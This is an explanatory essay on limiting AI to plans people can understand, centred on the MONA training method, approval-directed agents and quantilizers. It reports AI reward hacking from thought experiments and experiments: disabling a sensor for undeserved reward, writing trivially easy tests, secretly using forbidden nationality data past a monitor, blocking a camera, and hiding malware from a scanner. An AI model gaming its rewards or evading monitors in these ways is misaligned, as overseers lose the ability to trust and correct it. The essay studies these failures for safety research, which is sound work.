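# Should AI be limited to plans people can understand? The value lost and the harm avoided

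## Why the highest-scoring plan may not be the one people want

Researchers who want an artificial intelligence (AI) system to find a cure for a disease, for example, usually state a goal and let the system find a plan that meets it. A capable system can search through far more plans than any person could consider. It may find a treatment that no medical researcher would have thought of and that none can fully explain. It may also find a plan that meets the stated goal but does terrible harm, because the researchers left out something that everybody took for granted. One possible safeguard is to limit AI systems to plans that people can understand. This would prevent many of the disasters, but it would also rule out some of the best cures. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much value people would lose, and on how often and how badly an unlimited search goes wrong.

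### How a literal goal permits a disaster

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines such a disaster in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). People ask a highly capable AI system to cure cancer. The system reads the entire biomedical literature within hours and proposes millions of untested chemical compounds. Within weeks it has induced several kinds of tumour in every living person to test the compounds, "this being the fastest way to find a cure" (quoted in Danny Fortson's interview with Russell for *The Times* of London).

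This plan follows the instruction. Testing is a slow part of drug development, partly because a trial needs enough patients with the right disease, so a search for the fastest route will favour any step that increases their number. The people who set the goal would have refused that step, but they didn't include their objection in the goal, so the system doesn't consider it when comparing plans. It can choose the plan without any wish to hurt anyone. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives a smaller example of the same problem. The goal "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing the patient and destroying all her cells, including the cancerous ones.

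Russell doubts that anyone could write all the missing conditions into the goal. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he imagined a system asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds an efficient catalytic reaction that consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate over several hours. The designers add a condition about oxygen, but the next plan poisons the fish. They add a condition about fish, and then they have to think of the seaweed. A human assistant does not need such a list, because people often know that they do not know everything others care about. Someone sent for a coffee that turns out to cost 13 euros may well come back and ask before buying it.

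In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He sees very little chance that designers can specify the objective completely and correctly for a machine that acts in the real world. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask permission. This would address the oxygen problem only if the request for permission mentioned it. Asking also achieves little if nobody can follow the plan, so even under Russell's approach it matters whether people can understand it.

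### Proxy objectives and extreme solutions

An AI system pursues a proxy objective, a measurable goal that its designers give it in place of what people want. A drug-finding system might get a score for each compound that shrinks tumours in a test, though people want patients to live long and healthy lives. Researchers now list the exploitation of such gaps among the standard hazards of AI. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) includes "proxy gaming" among its types of risky AI behaviour, in which a system optimises the proxy and violates the objective behind it.

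The gap between what a plan scores and what people want is wider for some tasks than for others. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about a training method of the same name, compares several tasks. The rules of chess define exactly what counts as winning. Winning is also fairly clear in the video game StarCraft, although people may silently assume limits on how many actions a player takes per minute. Conversation and general computer use are so open-ended that it is hard to write any score that matches what the designer intends. Curing a disease is much more like these open-ended tasks than like chess, because a good cure has to respect an indefinite number of other things that patients and their neighbours value.

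An unintended extreme solution is a plan that scores very highly on the proxy objective but is harmful or worthless by the standard people meant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this failure "perverse instantiation", meaning that the system satisfies the goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who wrote it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) illustrates the term with a system trained to maximise the number of smiling humans. Such a system might satisfy its specification even better by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans. The harm would come from making the pictures, since the most effective way might be to dismantle large parts of the Earth for material.

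Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls much the same failure "edge instantiation". Ordinary plans tend to get middling scores, while the highest-scoring plan is often at the edge of what is possible, with some quantity pushed far beyond anything the people who set the goal had pictured (every living person as a trial patient, for instance).

This also explains why a badly stated goal can work well for years. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* points out that a weak system with the goal of curing a cancer will probably look for compounds that attack cancer cells, because it has no means of doing anything stranger. The same goal becomes dangerous when the system is powerful enough to carry out more extreme plans. Russell said on the World Economic Forum podcast that future versions of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media could use knowledge of human psychology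 to manipulate users far more effectively, so that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". That applies to systems with the wrong objective. A system with the right one would use the extra power to find the cure, so simply building weaker systems would give up that benefit.

### How training can reward the wrong plan

Designers often give a system its proxy objective through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens each action according to the total reward that follows it, including reward from later steps. In the notation that Farquhar and colleagues use, slightly simplified, training at step *i* favours the action that makes this sum as large as possible:

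$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *T* is the last step of the task. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and 𝔼 marks an average over the ways events might turn out. If γ is 0.9, an action that earns nothing now but leads to a reward of 10 two steps later is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so it beats an action that earns 5 immediately and nothing afterwards.

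Summing rewards across steps lets such a system learn to plan. It can learn to run an experiment that yields nothing by itself but makes the next one informative, and nobody has to see in advance why the first was worth running. For the same reason, it can learn to disable a sensor at step one so that it can collect undeserved reward at step three.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward in training but that the designers would reject if they understood it. A familiar and fairly mild example is sycophancy, where language models trained on human ratings learn to tell users what they probably want to hear. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a system does well in training but fails in new conditions. Farquhar and colleagues note that a system can generalise perfectly and still hack its reward, because the fault is in the reward itself. Developers mostly respond by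 changing the reward so that it no longer favours the bad behaviour. They can do this only if they notice the behaviour, and they may miss it when they cannot understand the system's plans.

### What "understandable" can mean

The word "understand" can refer to at least four different requirements for a plan, and much of the disagreement about the restriction comes from confusing them.

The strictest rule would allow only plans that a person could have devised. Under it, an AI system would contribute speed and labour to medicine but no new ideas. A slightly looser rule would require that a person could predict the plan, so that an oncologist who knew the goal would have named it among the likely choices. This still excludes every surprise, including the good ones. A much looser rule would allow any plan that a person could recognise as good when shown it. Mathematicians regularly follow proofs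 that they would never have found, and a pharmacologist may see at once why an unexpected compound should work. The loosest rule would let the person check the plan with help from software, other AI systems or a team with months to spare.

Under this restriction, a plan is understandable if a competent person can follow and judge its expected benefits before anyone carries it out, even if that person could not have devised it. An opaque plan is one that people cannot follow well enough to judge in advance.

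Farquhar and colleagues mean something very close to this when they write of plans that humans "predict to be good". People have to predict how the plan will turn out, but they need not guess beforehand which plan the system will choose. The method also lets the system explain why an action is a good idea before the overseer (the person, group or trusted system that judges an AI's actions) gives a verdict. An explanation is a kind of help, so the line between recognising a plan and checking it with help is blurred in practice. The researchers concede that letting the system argue for its actions can also make it more likely to win approval for a bad one.

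### Four groups of plans

A plan can be good or bad by the standard people meant, and it can be understandable or opaque. That makes four groups, each shown here with a medical example.

| | Good by the standard people meant | Bad by the standard people meant |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | A compound that attacks cancer cells by a mechanism pharmacologists can trace | Inducing tumours in everyone to speed up drug trials |
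| Opaque | A treatment that works through interactions nobody can follow | A treatment that does delayed harm through interactions nobody can follow |

Russell's tumour plan belongs in the upper row because anyone who read it in full would understand it and refuse it. It ends in disaster because the system acts without showing the plan to anybody, or because people see only separate pieces of it that look harmless. The ocean catalyst is harder to place because it depends on whether chemists can work out from the proposal that the reaction will consume the oxygen. If they can, the plan is understandable and bad, and they will reject it. If they can't, the plan is opaque.

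Limiting an AI system to plans people can understand rules out the good plans they can't understand as well as the bad ones. The system can still propose bad plans that people can understand, and an overseer has to reject those. Overseers will sometimes fail to do this, just as sycophancy persists because people give high ratings to answers that deserve low ones. The restriction therefore doesn't make the remaining plans safe, but it does give the overseer a fair chance of judging them.

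Limiting AI to plans people can understand rules out good opaque plans as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that systems trained with their method will not learn harmful strategies that people cannot comprehend, but will also miss incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good. They write that which effect matters more depends on how important the upside and downside of novelty are and on how likely training is to find each kind of strategy. The likelihood matters because forbidding an opaque plan, whether it would cure a disease or cause a catastrophe, makes no difference if training would never have found it.

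### A discovery or an error in the score

If people could tell good opaque plans from bad ones, they could keep the cures, discard the rest and avoid the dilemma, but a high score doesn't distinguish the two. Farquhar and colleagues give two explanations for an incomprehensible strategy with a high reward. Either the strategy is good and humans never discovered it, or it is bad and has led into unfamiliar conditions where the reward no longer measures what it should. In the board game Go, the rules settle who has won, so a high-scoring surprise is a real discovery, as with Move 37, a move by the program AlphaGo that baffled top players at first. Medicine has no equivalent rules, so a high-scoring surprise there could have either explanation.

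Imagine that a search returns 100 opaque treatments with equally high scores, of which 80 work as hoped and 20 do serious harm that the score does not reflect. An overseer who cannot understand any of them cannot pick out the 20, and in a real case would not know that the number was 20. That number could easily rise as the search grows more intense, because a measure tends to become less useful once people or machines optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Farquhar and colleagues conclude that one cannot in general assume that humans will notice this situation, or that they can decide which explanation is true.

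Testing the treatments on a few volunteers would settle many cases. Such a trial works best when harm appears soon and affects only the participants, and it is much less useful for detecting harm that takes twenty years to emerge. A plan that acts on the whole atmosphere can't be tested in a small trial, and Fortson reports Russell's warning that we get no second chance with systems that have global reach.

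People who accept this can still disagree about what to do. Farquhar and colleagues favour training future, strongly superhuman AI systems to use only plans that people understand, even though this means losing the good ones they don't. Others would limit how hard a system searches, for instance by having it choose at random among the better actions in a trusted range, so that it seldom reaches an extreme solution. A more permissive approach is to use plans that nobody understands when people can measure the results well and the expected gain justifies the risk. Another approach is to make strong plans checkable, so that people with suitable help can judge plans they couldn't judge alone.

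## The case for training AI to use only plans people understand

Reinforcement learning makes it difficult for a developer to inspect an AI system's plans and reject the ones nobody can follow, because the system never states its plan. It takes one action after another, and the plan shows only in how the actions fit together. Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the training instead, so that the system isn't rewarded for learning plans its overseer can't follow. The overseer then doesn't have to catch the system misbehaving, which matters most when people would miss the misbehaviour. The change also removes the reward for brilliant plans that the overseer can't follow, a loss the researchers accept.

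### Approval-directed agents

The method builds on approval-directed agents, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Most AI safety work at the time was based on the assumption that an advanced system would pursue a goal, and focused on how people could give it the right one. Christiano's agent has no such goal. It estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed system told to cure cancer would look for the action most likely to end the disease, even if that meant giving everybody tumours to speed up drug trials. An approval-directed system would look for the action that a careful oncologist would rate most highly, and the oncologist would rate the tumour plan very low.

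This protection also limits the agent. It takes an action only if both it and its overseer think the action is good, so its decisions can be only as good as the less able of the two allows. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thought were good, even if it could see better ones. Christiano hoped that overseers would become more capable along with the agents, but he gave an example of the problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. An AI system asks to design a particle accelerator in a certain way and gives an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse, he said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

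Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that they could test on language models. One of them, David Lindner of Google DeepMind, told Daniel Filan in a June 2025 podcast interview that the underlying ideas were not new. He said much of the early work went into sorting out what people had meant by several overlapping proposals.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because each action gets credit only for the reward it receives at that step. An overseer provides the non-myopic approval by judging how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

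Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the largest sum of reward now and expected later reward. MONA keeps the immediate reward, which the researchers write as $r^I$, but replaces the expected later reward with the overseer's approval, $r^A$. It therefore favours the action that maximises this sum:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Training then goes as follows:

1. The system takes an action.
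2. The task returns any immediate reward, which is often zero in the middle of a long task.
3. The overseer considers the situation and the action, and estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer does this without looking at what happened next.
4. The training algorithm strengthens or weakens the action according to the sum of those two numbers.
5. The system moves on to its next action. Whatever it earns there has no effect on how strongly the algorithm reinforced the earlier one.

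Suppose a laboratory system can begin by either running a preliminary experiment or disabling a sensor, and neither earns an immediate reward. The experiment leads to a legitimate reward of 6 two steps later, while disabling the sensor lets the system collect an undeserved 10 at the same point. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the experiment is worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86 under ordinary training and the sabotage is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so ordinary training favours the sabotage. Under MONA, neither later reward counts. An overseer who can see the point of the experiment might give it an approval of 3, and might give 0 to disabling a sensor for no apparent reason, without having to work out what the sabotage was for.

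Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA can both produce a system that acts with the future in mind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, late rewards reinforce the early actions that led to them, even if nobody could explain the connection. MONA relies on an overseer's approval instead, so an early action gains credit for its future benefits only when the overseer expects them. MONA also differs from what AI developers now usually call process supervision, in which they reward individual steps but still train the system to maximise the sum of those rewards. Late rewards can then still reinforce early actions, and the system can learn a process that looks good at each step but cheats overall.

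Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA as a theorem about incentives. They draw the task as a diagram, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over part of the diagram if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that part, to a score used to evaluate the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state of the world, each state affects the one after it, and each state affects a reward used in that evaluation. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the task. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two scores and the state its action directly produces, but no later states or rewards.

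Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, which gives it a reason to make an action look better than it is. The theorem also covers only what the training rewards, and a system may pick up aims in other ways.

Two further results show that a system restricted in this way can do more than copy people. If the approval equals the long-run reward that an expert would go on to earn after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. This is because at each step it takes the action that would be best if the expert then took over, which can be better than the action the expert would have taken. If the approval equals the long-run reward under the best possible behaviour, MONA finds that behaviour.

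Both results measure performance by the reward that the designers wrote down. Filan pointed out in the interview that if that reward is faulty, an overseer who predicted it perfectly and approved on that basis would teach the system the same hacks as ordinary training. MONA is safer only if the overseer fails to foresee the undeserved reward, or foresees it and refuses to approve.

### Why approval must not depend on results

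An overseer might wait to see how each action turns out before approving it, hoping to judge it better, but that would undo the protection. If disabling the sensor led to a high score and the overseer then approved of it, the approval would pass the later reward back to the earlier action.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, which become roughly less safe as they depend more on results.

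| How the overseer arrives at an approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts how useful the action would be if the overseer finished the task | Among the safest, but rules out plans that the overseer couldn't complete |
| Predicts how useful the action would be if the AI system carried on | Allows plans that the overseer can recognise as good but couldn't carry out |
| Asks a research team, or a prediction market where people bet on the result | Allows more plans, but the forecasters may foresee a high score without mentioning that it is undeserved |
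| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The system can gain by nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the system finish the task in a simulator | Much the same incentives as ordinary training, except for hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| Lets the system finish the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

The researchers expect that basing approval on how useful an action is predicted to be, assuming the system carries on, will often be the right choice. This also fits the definition of an understandable plan best, because the overseer has to see why the action helps but needn't have thought of it. The overseer could commission months of research on a single proposed action before deciding whether to approve it, as long as nobody took the action to find out what it did.

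### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three small tasks that they designed to make multi-step reward hacking possible. They define this as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward. In the two language-model tasks, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could also strengthen the first.

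In one task, a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass. It then wrote the program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 for whether they were valid and correct, but the researchers didn't tell it to check whether they covered the problem well. The researchers had 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation, each with 10 to 20 trustworthy tests that the model never saw. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

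Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but far too easy. In Lindner's example, a model asked for a program that counts the items in a list would test only an empty list, for which the right answer is zero, and then write a program that always returned zero. The model earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times and confirmed that the MONA models had also tried the cheating strategy during training but had not learned it.

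Filan asked why MONA discouraged the easy tests, since they were correct and should have earned as much reward at the first step as thorough ones. Lindner thought that the copy of Gemini that scored the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, even though it wasn't told to. He also expected the model to tend to write sensible tests from the start, and nothing in MONA would push it to stop. The researchers didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Both methods used the same scorer, so the comparison still shows that ordinary training created the pressure to cheat. But MONA's good result also depended on the scorer slightly favoring good work, which a less helpful overseer might not do.

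The loan experiment used invented applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any reference to it. It then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the model could score higher by cheating. They labelled each application by whether income exceeded expenses, reversed 30% of the labels at random, and assigned nationalities to match the final labels. Nationality therefore predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

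The MONA model scored roughly at that limit. The ordinarily trained model scored well above it, which should have been impossible without the forbidden information, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either case. To investigate, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. This greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but did not change the MONA model's. The pattern held across five runs of each method.

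They also used the loan task to test approval that depended on results. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The optimisation was still myopic, but the model learned to let nationality influence the decisions again. This is direct evidence that myopic training isn't enough when approval depends on results.

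Lindner was less sure why the MONA model never learned to exploit traces of nationality that might remain in a summary by accident. He guessed that the training was too weak and that stronger optimisation might still produce the behaviour. The task was also easy, partly because the applications were short and the summaries could be any length, so the model could repeat everything relevant. With long applications and short summaries, Lindner expected MONA to lose some performance unless the overseer also rewarded useful content.

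### Longer plans and noisier approval

The researchers used a task called Camera Dropbox to study what happens when rewards flow back over several steps but not all the way, which two-step tasks can't show. An agent pushes boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera watching the hole ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. It can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then getting both boxes into the hole. Even if that took all 50 steps, it would score at least 1.5 (2 − 0.5), while the intended behaviour scores at most 1.

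Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval of each action on how well an agent that only ever pushed in one box would do after it. They then varied the planning horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera, at first only from positions where the trick needed the fewest moves. At long horizons, they almost always blocked it.

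The researchers also added random errors to the approval, to imitate an overseer who often misjudges actions. A one-step agent then sometimes failed at the task. A somewhat longer horizon made up for the errors, and the agent still did the job without cheating over a range of horizons, which Lindner recalled as something like 5 to 15 steps. The range shrank as the errors grew, though less than he had expected. He agreed with Filan that random errors are an easy test, because a real overseer is more likely to repeat the same mistake. A consistent error in favour of blocking cameras would be much worse than a random one.

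In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the range of safe horizons grew as blocking it became harder. A developer can't rely on this without knowing how many steps the easiest hack takes.

MONA might work merely by steering an agent away from trying the hack, or by removing the reward for it. An experiment in Camera Dropbox helped to separate these explanations. The researchers took a neural network that already cheated every time and continued its training with MONA. It stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour, which supports the explanation about rewards. Ordinary training led neural networks to cheat in only two runs out of three. The network in the third run never found the hack and earned much less reward.

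A shorter horizon doesn't always mean less powerful behaviour. Lindner described a small counterexample from the paper, with numbers of this kind. One path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, while the other gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path, which totals 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, which totals −91. So a short-sighted agent can reach a distant result by luck, and that result could as easily be a successful hack as a good outcome. The researchers couldn't find assumptions they were happy with that would rule this out, so MONA has no guarantee. They think an agent that stumbles on a hack is much less dangerous than one that searches for it.

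In all three tasks, the strategy that MONA failed to learn was a bad one, and none of the tasks contained an excellent but opaque plan. Lindner told Filan that the experiments had not shown much of a trade-off, because the measured reward was wrong in every case and MONA did better on the real task. The experiments support the claim that the restriction can prevent harm, but they do not show how many good plans it would rule out in medicine or engineering.

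### What happens when the overseer is a trained model

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could calculate ideal approval because they knew exactly what the agent should do. Outside such a toy environment, people would probably train a model to predict approval, and that model would make mistakes. Heath, an independent researcher, examined this problem in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), starting with neural-network results that the original team had released. In those data, ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with ideal approval ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training runs, so these figures confirm what the team found but are not an independent replication.

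He then replaced the ideal approval with two simple trained models. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the difference between the two was used as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked its reward, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of cases.

The shortfall may come from very short training. That run lasted 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original work, and Heath tried most settings only once. Short training may also explain the absence of hacking, since, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Longer runs might have restored the intended behaviour or brought the hacking back. The experiment shows that a learned overseer can be much less useful than an ideal one, at least early in training, but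 it doesn't settle whether the safety would last.

### Harm within a single step

MONA does not prevent a single bad action that earns high approval by itself. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers relied on a penalty for long programs to discourage this. MONA does not prevent sycophancy either, because one flattering answer can earn a high rating.

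MONA's protection therefore depends on how much the system can do in one step. If a drug-finding system could design a compound, manufacture it and give it to patients in a single step, it could cause a disaster within that step, and MONA would offer no protection. If each step only proposed the next experiment, an overseer could stop the project between experiments. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps well short of the size at which the system could do unacceptable harm. Lindner would make them as large as possible within that limit, because larger steps let the system find better strategies. On a research task, he suggested, developers might judge the approach after an hour's work rather than wait a day for the final result.

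The researchers argue that a single step is easier to judge than a sequence because it offers fewer ways to deceive the overseer. A long sequence can also lead to new situations, where people are more inclined to trust the score. This argument is persuasive for the small steps of current systems, but less reassuring for a strongly superhuman system, which might do a lot of damage in one short step or find one very convincing argument. The researchers concede that steps might need to be very short and that nobody knows how short. Very short steps would mean many more approvals, and Lindner expects approval to be the expensive part of the method.

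### Bad plans that win approval

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a deeper objection in 2020, before MONA existed, when he argued against myopic training. To judge whether an action is useful, an overseer usually imagines where it will lead and decides whether that future looks good. If overseers misjudge that future, they will reward a bad long-term plan, even though the AI is trained to optimise only one step ahead. Filan put the objection to Lindner with a version of Ngo's example, in which an AI system writes the opening of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda in favour of AI.

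Lindner accepted that such behaviour could earn the highest possible approval under MONA, but replied that training is unlikely to produce it. A learning system changes its behaviour gradually, and each change has to earn more approval than the alternatives at that moment. The first steps of a hack generally look strange or pointless to an overseer, so they earn less approval than the first steps of an honest plan. He suggested that those who raise the objection tend to assume a system that is already planning to deceive people.

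Filan answered with a story in which the overseer does approve every small change. A system that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves the overseer pleasantly woozy. The overseer expects to be happy with the results and approves, which encourages slightly stronger versions. Lindner saw no reason this couldn't happen in the story as told. He thought the question was how often an action that looks good now also happens to set up a hack. He also thought that a person who saw a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving would be more suspicious than one who had already taken it.

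In their discussion, the most dangerous overseer is one who correctly foresees that an action will lead to a high score but not how the system will get it. An overseer who can't foresee the high score has no reason to approve the action, and one who also sees the dishonest way of getting it will refuse. Lindner thought the dangerous case would be rare when a person simply thinks a plan through, though he agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

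The hardest case Filan put to Lindner was an AI system that proposes to create another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company, and give it the task. The overseer can read the new optimiser's instructions and predict that it will meet its target, but can't predict how. In medicine, the AI might propose handing the search for a cure to a better search program. If the overseer approves because the program is likely to find something, the restriction no longer excludes opaque plans, since any of them could be carried out through one understandable step. Lindner replied that the overseer would really be approving the expected result, and that designers have to avoid such approvals. He said the team had no general solution.

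Requiring the overseer to understand the means as well as the expected result would exclude Filan's proposal. It would also exclude much useful delegation, since people routinely hand work to experts and software whose methods they can't follow. So the protection MONA gives and the value it gives up both depend on the approval rule. Lindner's reply to Ngo is plausible for the hacks in the experiments, whose early steps did look pointless. Neither he nor Ngo offers evidence on how often the early steps of a dangerous plan would look like good work to an expert.

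Ngo also worried that a system could learn to plan for itself even if its training never rewarded long plans. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this is possible. For example, a model that developers have given a stable character may pursue hacks that its training didn't directly encourage. Christiano reported on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, that Yudkowsky had raised a similar objection to his earlier proposals. A system that learns to predict what people approve of might wrongly conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some quantity, and end up killing its users. MONA changes what training rewards, so it makes such an outcome less likely only to the extent that the system's aims follow from those rewards.

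### When the restriction would be worth using

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. They thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes of their use too low, to justify giving up performance. Developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe, so the researchers advised them to improve their monitoring first.

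That advice came with a warning about using a monitor's verdict as part of the reward. The researchers imagine a system that is trained to make money through a computer and discovers that it can send malicious software and demand ransoms. A basic scanner would probably catch the software. If the developers then penalised the system whenever the scanner found something, ordinary training could teach it to hide the software rather than stop sending it. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The same thing had already happened in the loan experiment, where a monitor penalised references to nationality. MONA reduces the danger because the overseer gives no approval for concealment that seems to have no use.

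For this reason they make an exception even for fairly weak systems. If developers can't tolerate rare hidden failures of some kind, and don't trust their monitor to find them all, MONA may already be worth using despite its drawbacks. They expect the case for it to get stronger as systems become more capable and take on tasks with vague measures of success. They consider a model's ability to copy itself a particular reason to presume that some reward hacking will escape detection or correction. The advice against using MONA was based on a judgement about the systems of early 2025, and developers of more capable systems would have to make that judgement again.

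Part of the method was already common practice. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward. Lindner called this "kind of MONA already", because the training typically optimises one response at a time. The restriction would matter more for agents that carry out long tasks, where developers would have to give up training on the final result. The researchers themselves said MONA would also have made AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn.

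Lindner doesn't think the restriction would hold AI systems to a human level. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would never have thought of it himself. He believes a system trained on the approval of many strong researchers could become much better at research than any of them. He hopes such systems would be good enough to automate work on AI safety, with much less risk than systems trained on results. The experiments were too small to test that hope. The team had first tried to build more realistic versions, but this was more than a year before the interview, and language models were still too weak. Lindner said these more realistic tests were the follow-up he most wanted to see.

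## The case for limiting how hard an AI searches

MONA protects people only if an overseer can judge each step. Other researchers ask much less of the overseer, because they think the danger comes from extreme optimisation. They think designers should limit how hard the system searches, and that it matters little whether anyone understands its plan. Such a system could use a treatment that no one understands, as long as it was close to something people might ordinarily try.

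### Accepting a plan that is good enough

The simplest way to search less hard is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that reaches a set standard instead of looking for the best one. A drug-finding system might stop at the first treatment it expected to cure 90% of patients. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, illustrates the idea with a machine that makes paperclips. If its target is an expected nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser would keep making more. Even a maximiser that got no credit beyond a fixed number might keep recounting its paperclips to be more certain it had reached that number.

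Armstrong objects that a satisficer can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected score, so its expected score is at least as high as that of a satisficer with the same goal. The satisficer's rule doesn't forbid this change, and for a system that can rewrite its own code, making it may be much easier than working out a complicated plan.

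A reader of the post supplied a case in which the change is the only way to reach the target. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight. If it wins, it can accept nine or refuse them and get ten. The satisficer predicts that it would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, so it expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

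Other readers replied that a satisficer that already meets its target has no reason to change. But it also has no reason to stay as it is, because all acceptable plans rank equally under the rule. The rule also allows wild gambles. One chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gives an expected ten, which passes the test. A cap on how many paperclips count would remove that gamble, but it would bring back the problem of the machine that recounts them.

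Satisficing has a more basic problem in medicine. The plan in Russell's example, giving everyone tumours, would pass any threshold that a legitimate cure could pass. Satisficing therefore gives up the guarantee of the best available cure without ruling out the disastrous plan.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for choosing actions and called a system that follows it a quantilizer. According to MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to a trusted range of actions. These could be the probabilities that a person would take each action. The system ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, *q*.

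Suppose medical researchers would ordinarily propose 1,000 treatment plans. With *q* at 10%, the system scores all 1,000, keeps the best 100 and picks one of them at random. With *q* at 100%, it copies the researchers. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, but it can still choose only among things people might do.

Under this rule, a plan that hardly anyone would propose is still unlikely to be picked, however well it scores. In MIRI's example, a system told to reduce cancer could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A quantilizer would seldom pick that plan if it had a low probability in the base distribution.

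Taylor can answer Armstrong with the same reasoning. Building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a target, but if people rarely build one, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. This answer depends on people rarely building maximisers, and they already hand much of their work to software. A base distribution that copied them would therefore include a lot of delegation, some of it perhaps to a strong optimiser.

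### The limit on expected harm

Taylor's main result limits how much harm a quantilizer can do compared with the people it imitates. Let *D(a)* be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q(a)* the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and scales up what is left until the probabilities add to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

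$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let *c(a)* be the harm that action *a* does and the score ignores, with *c(a)* never below zero. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

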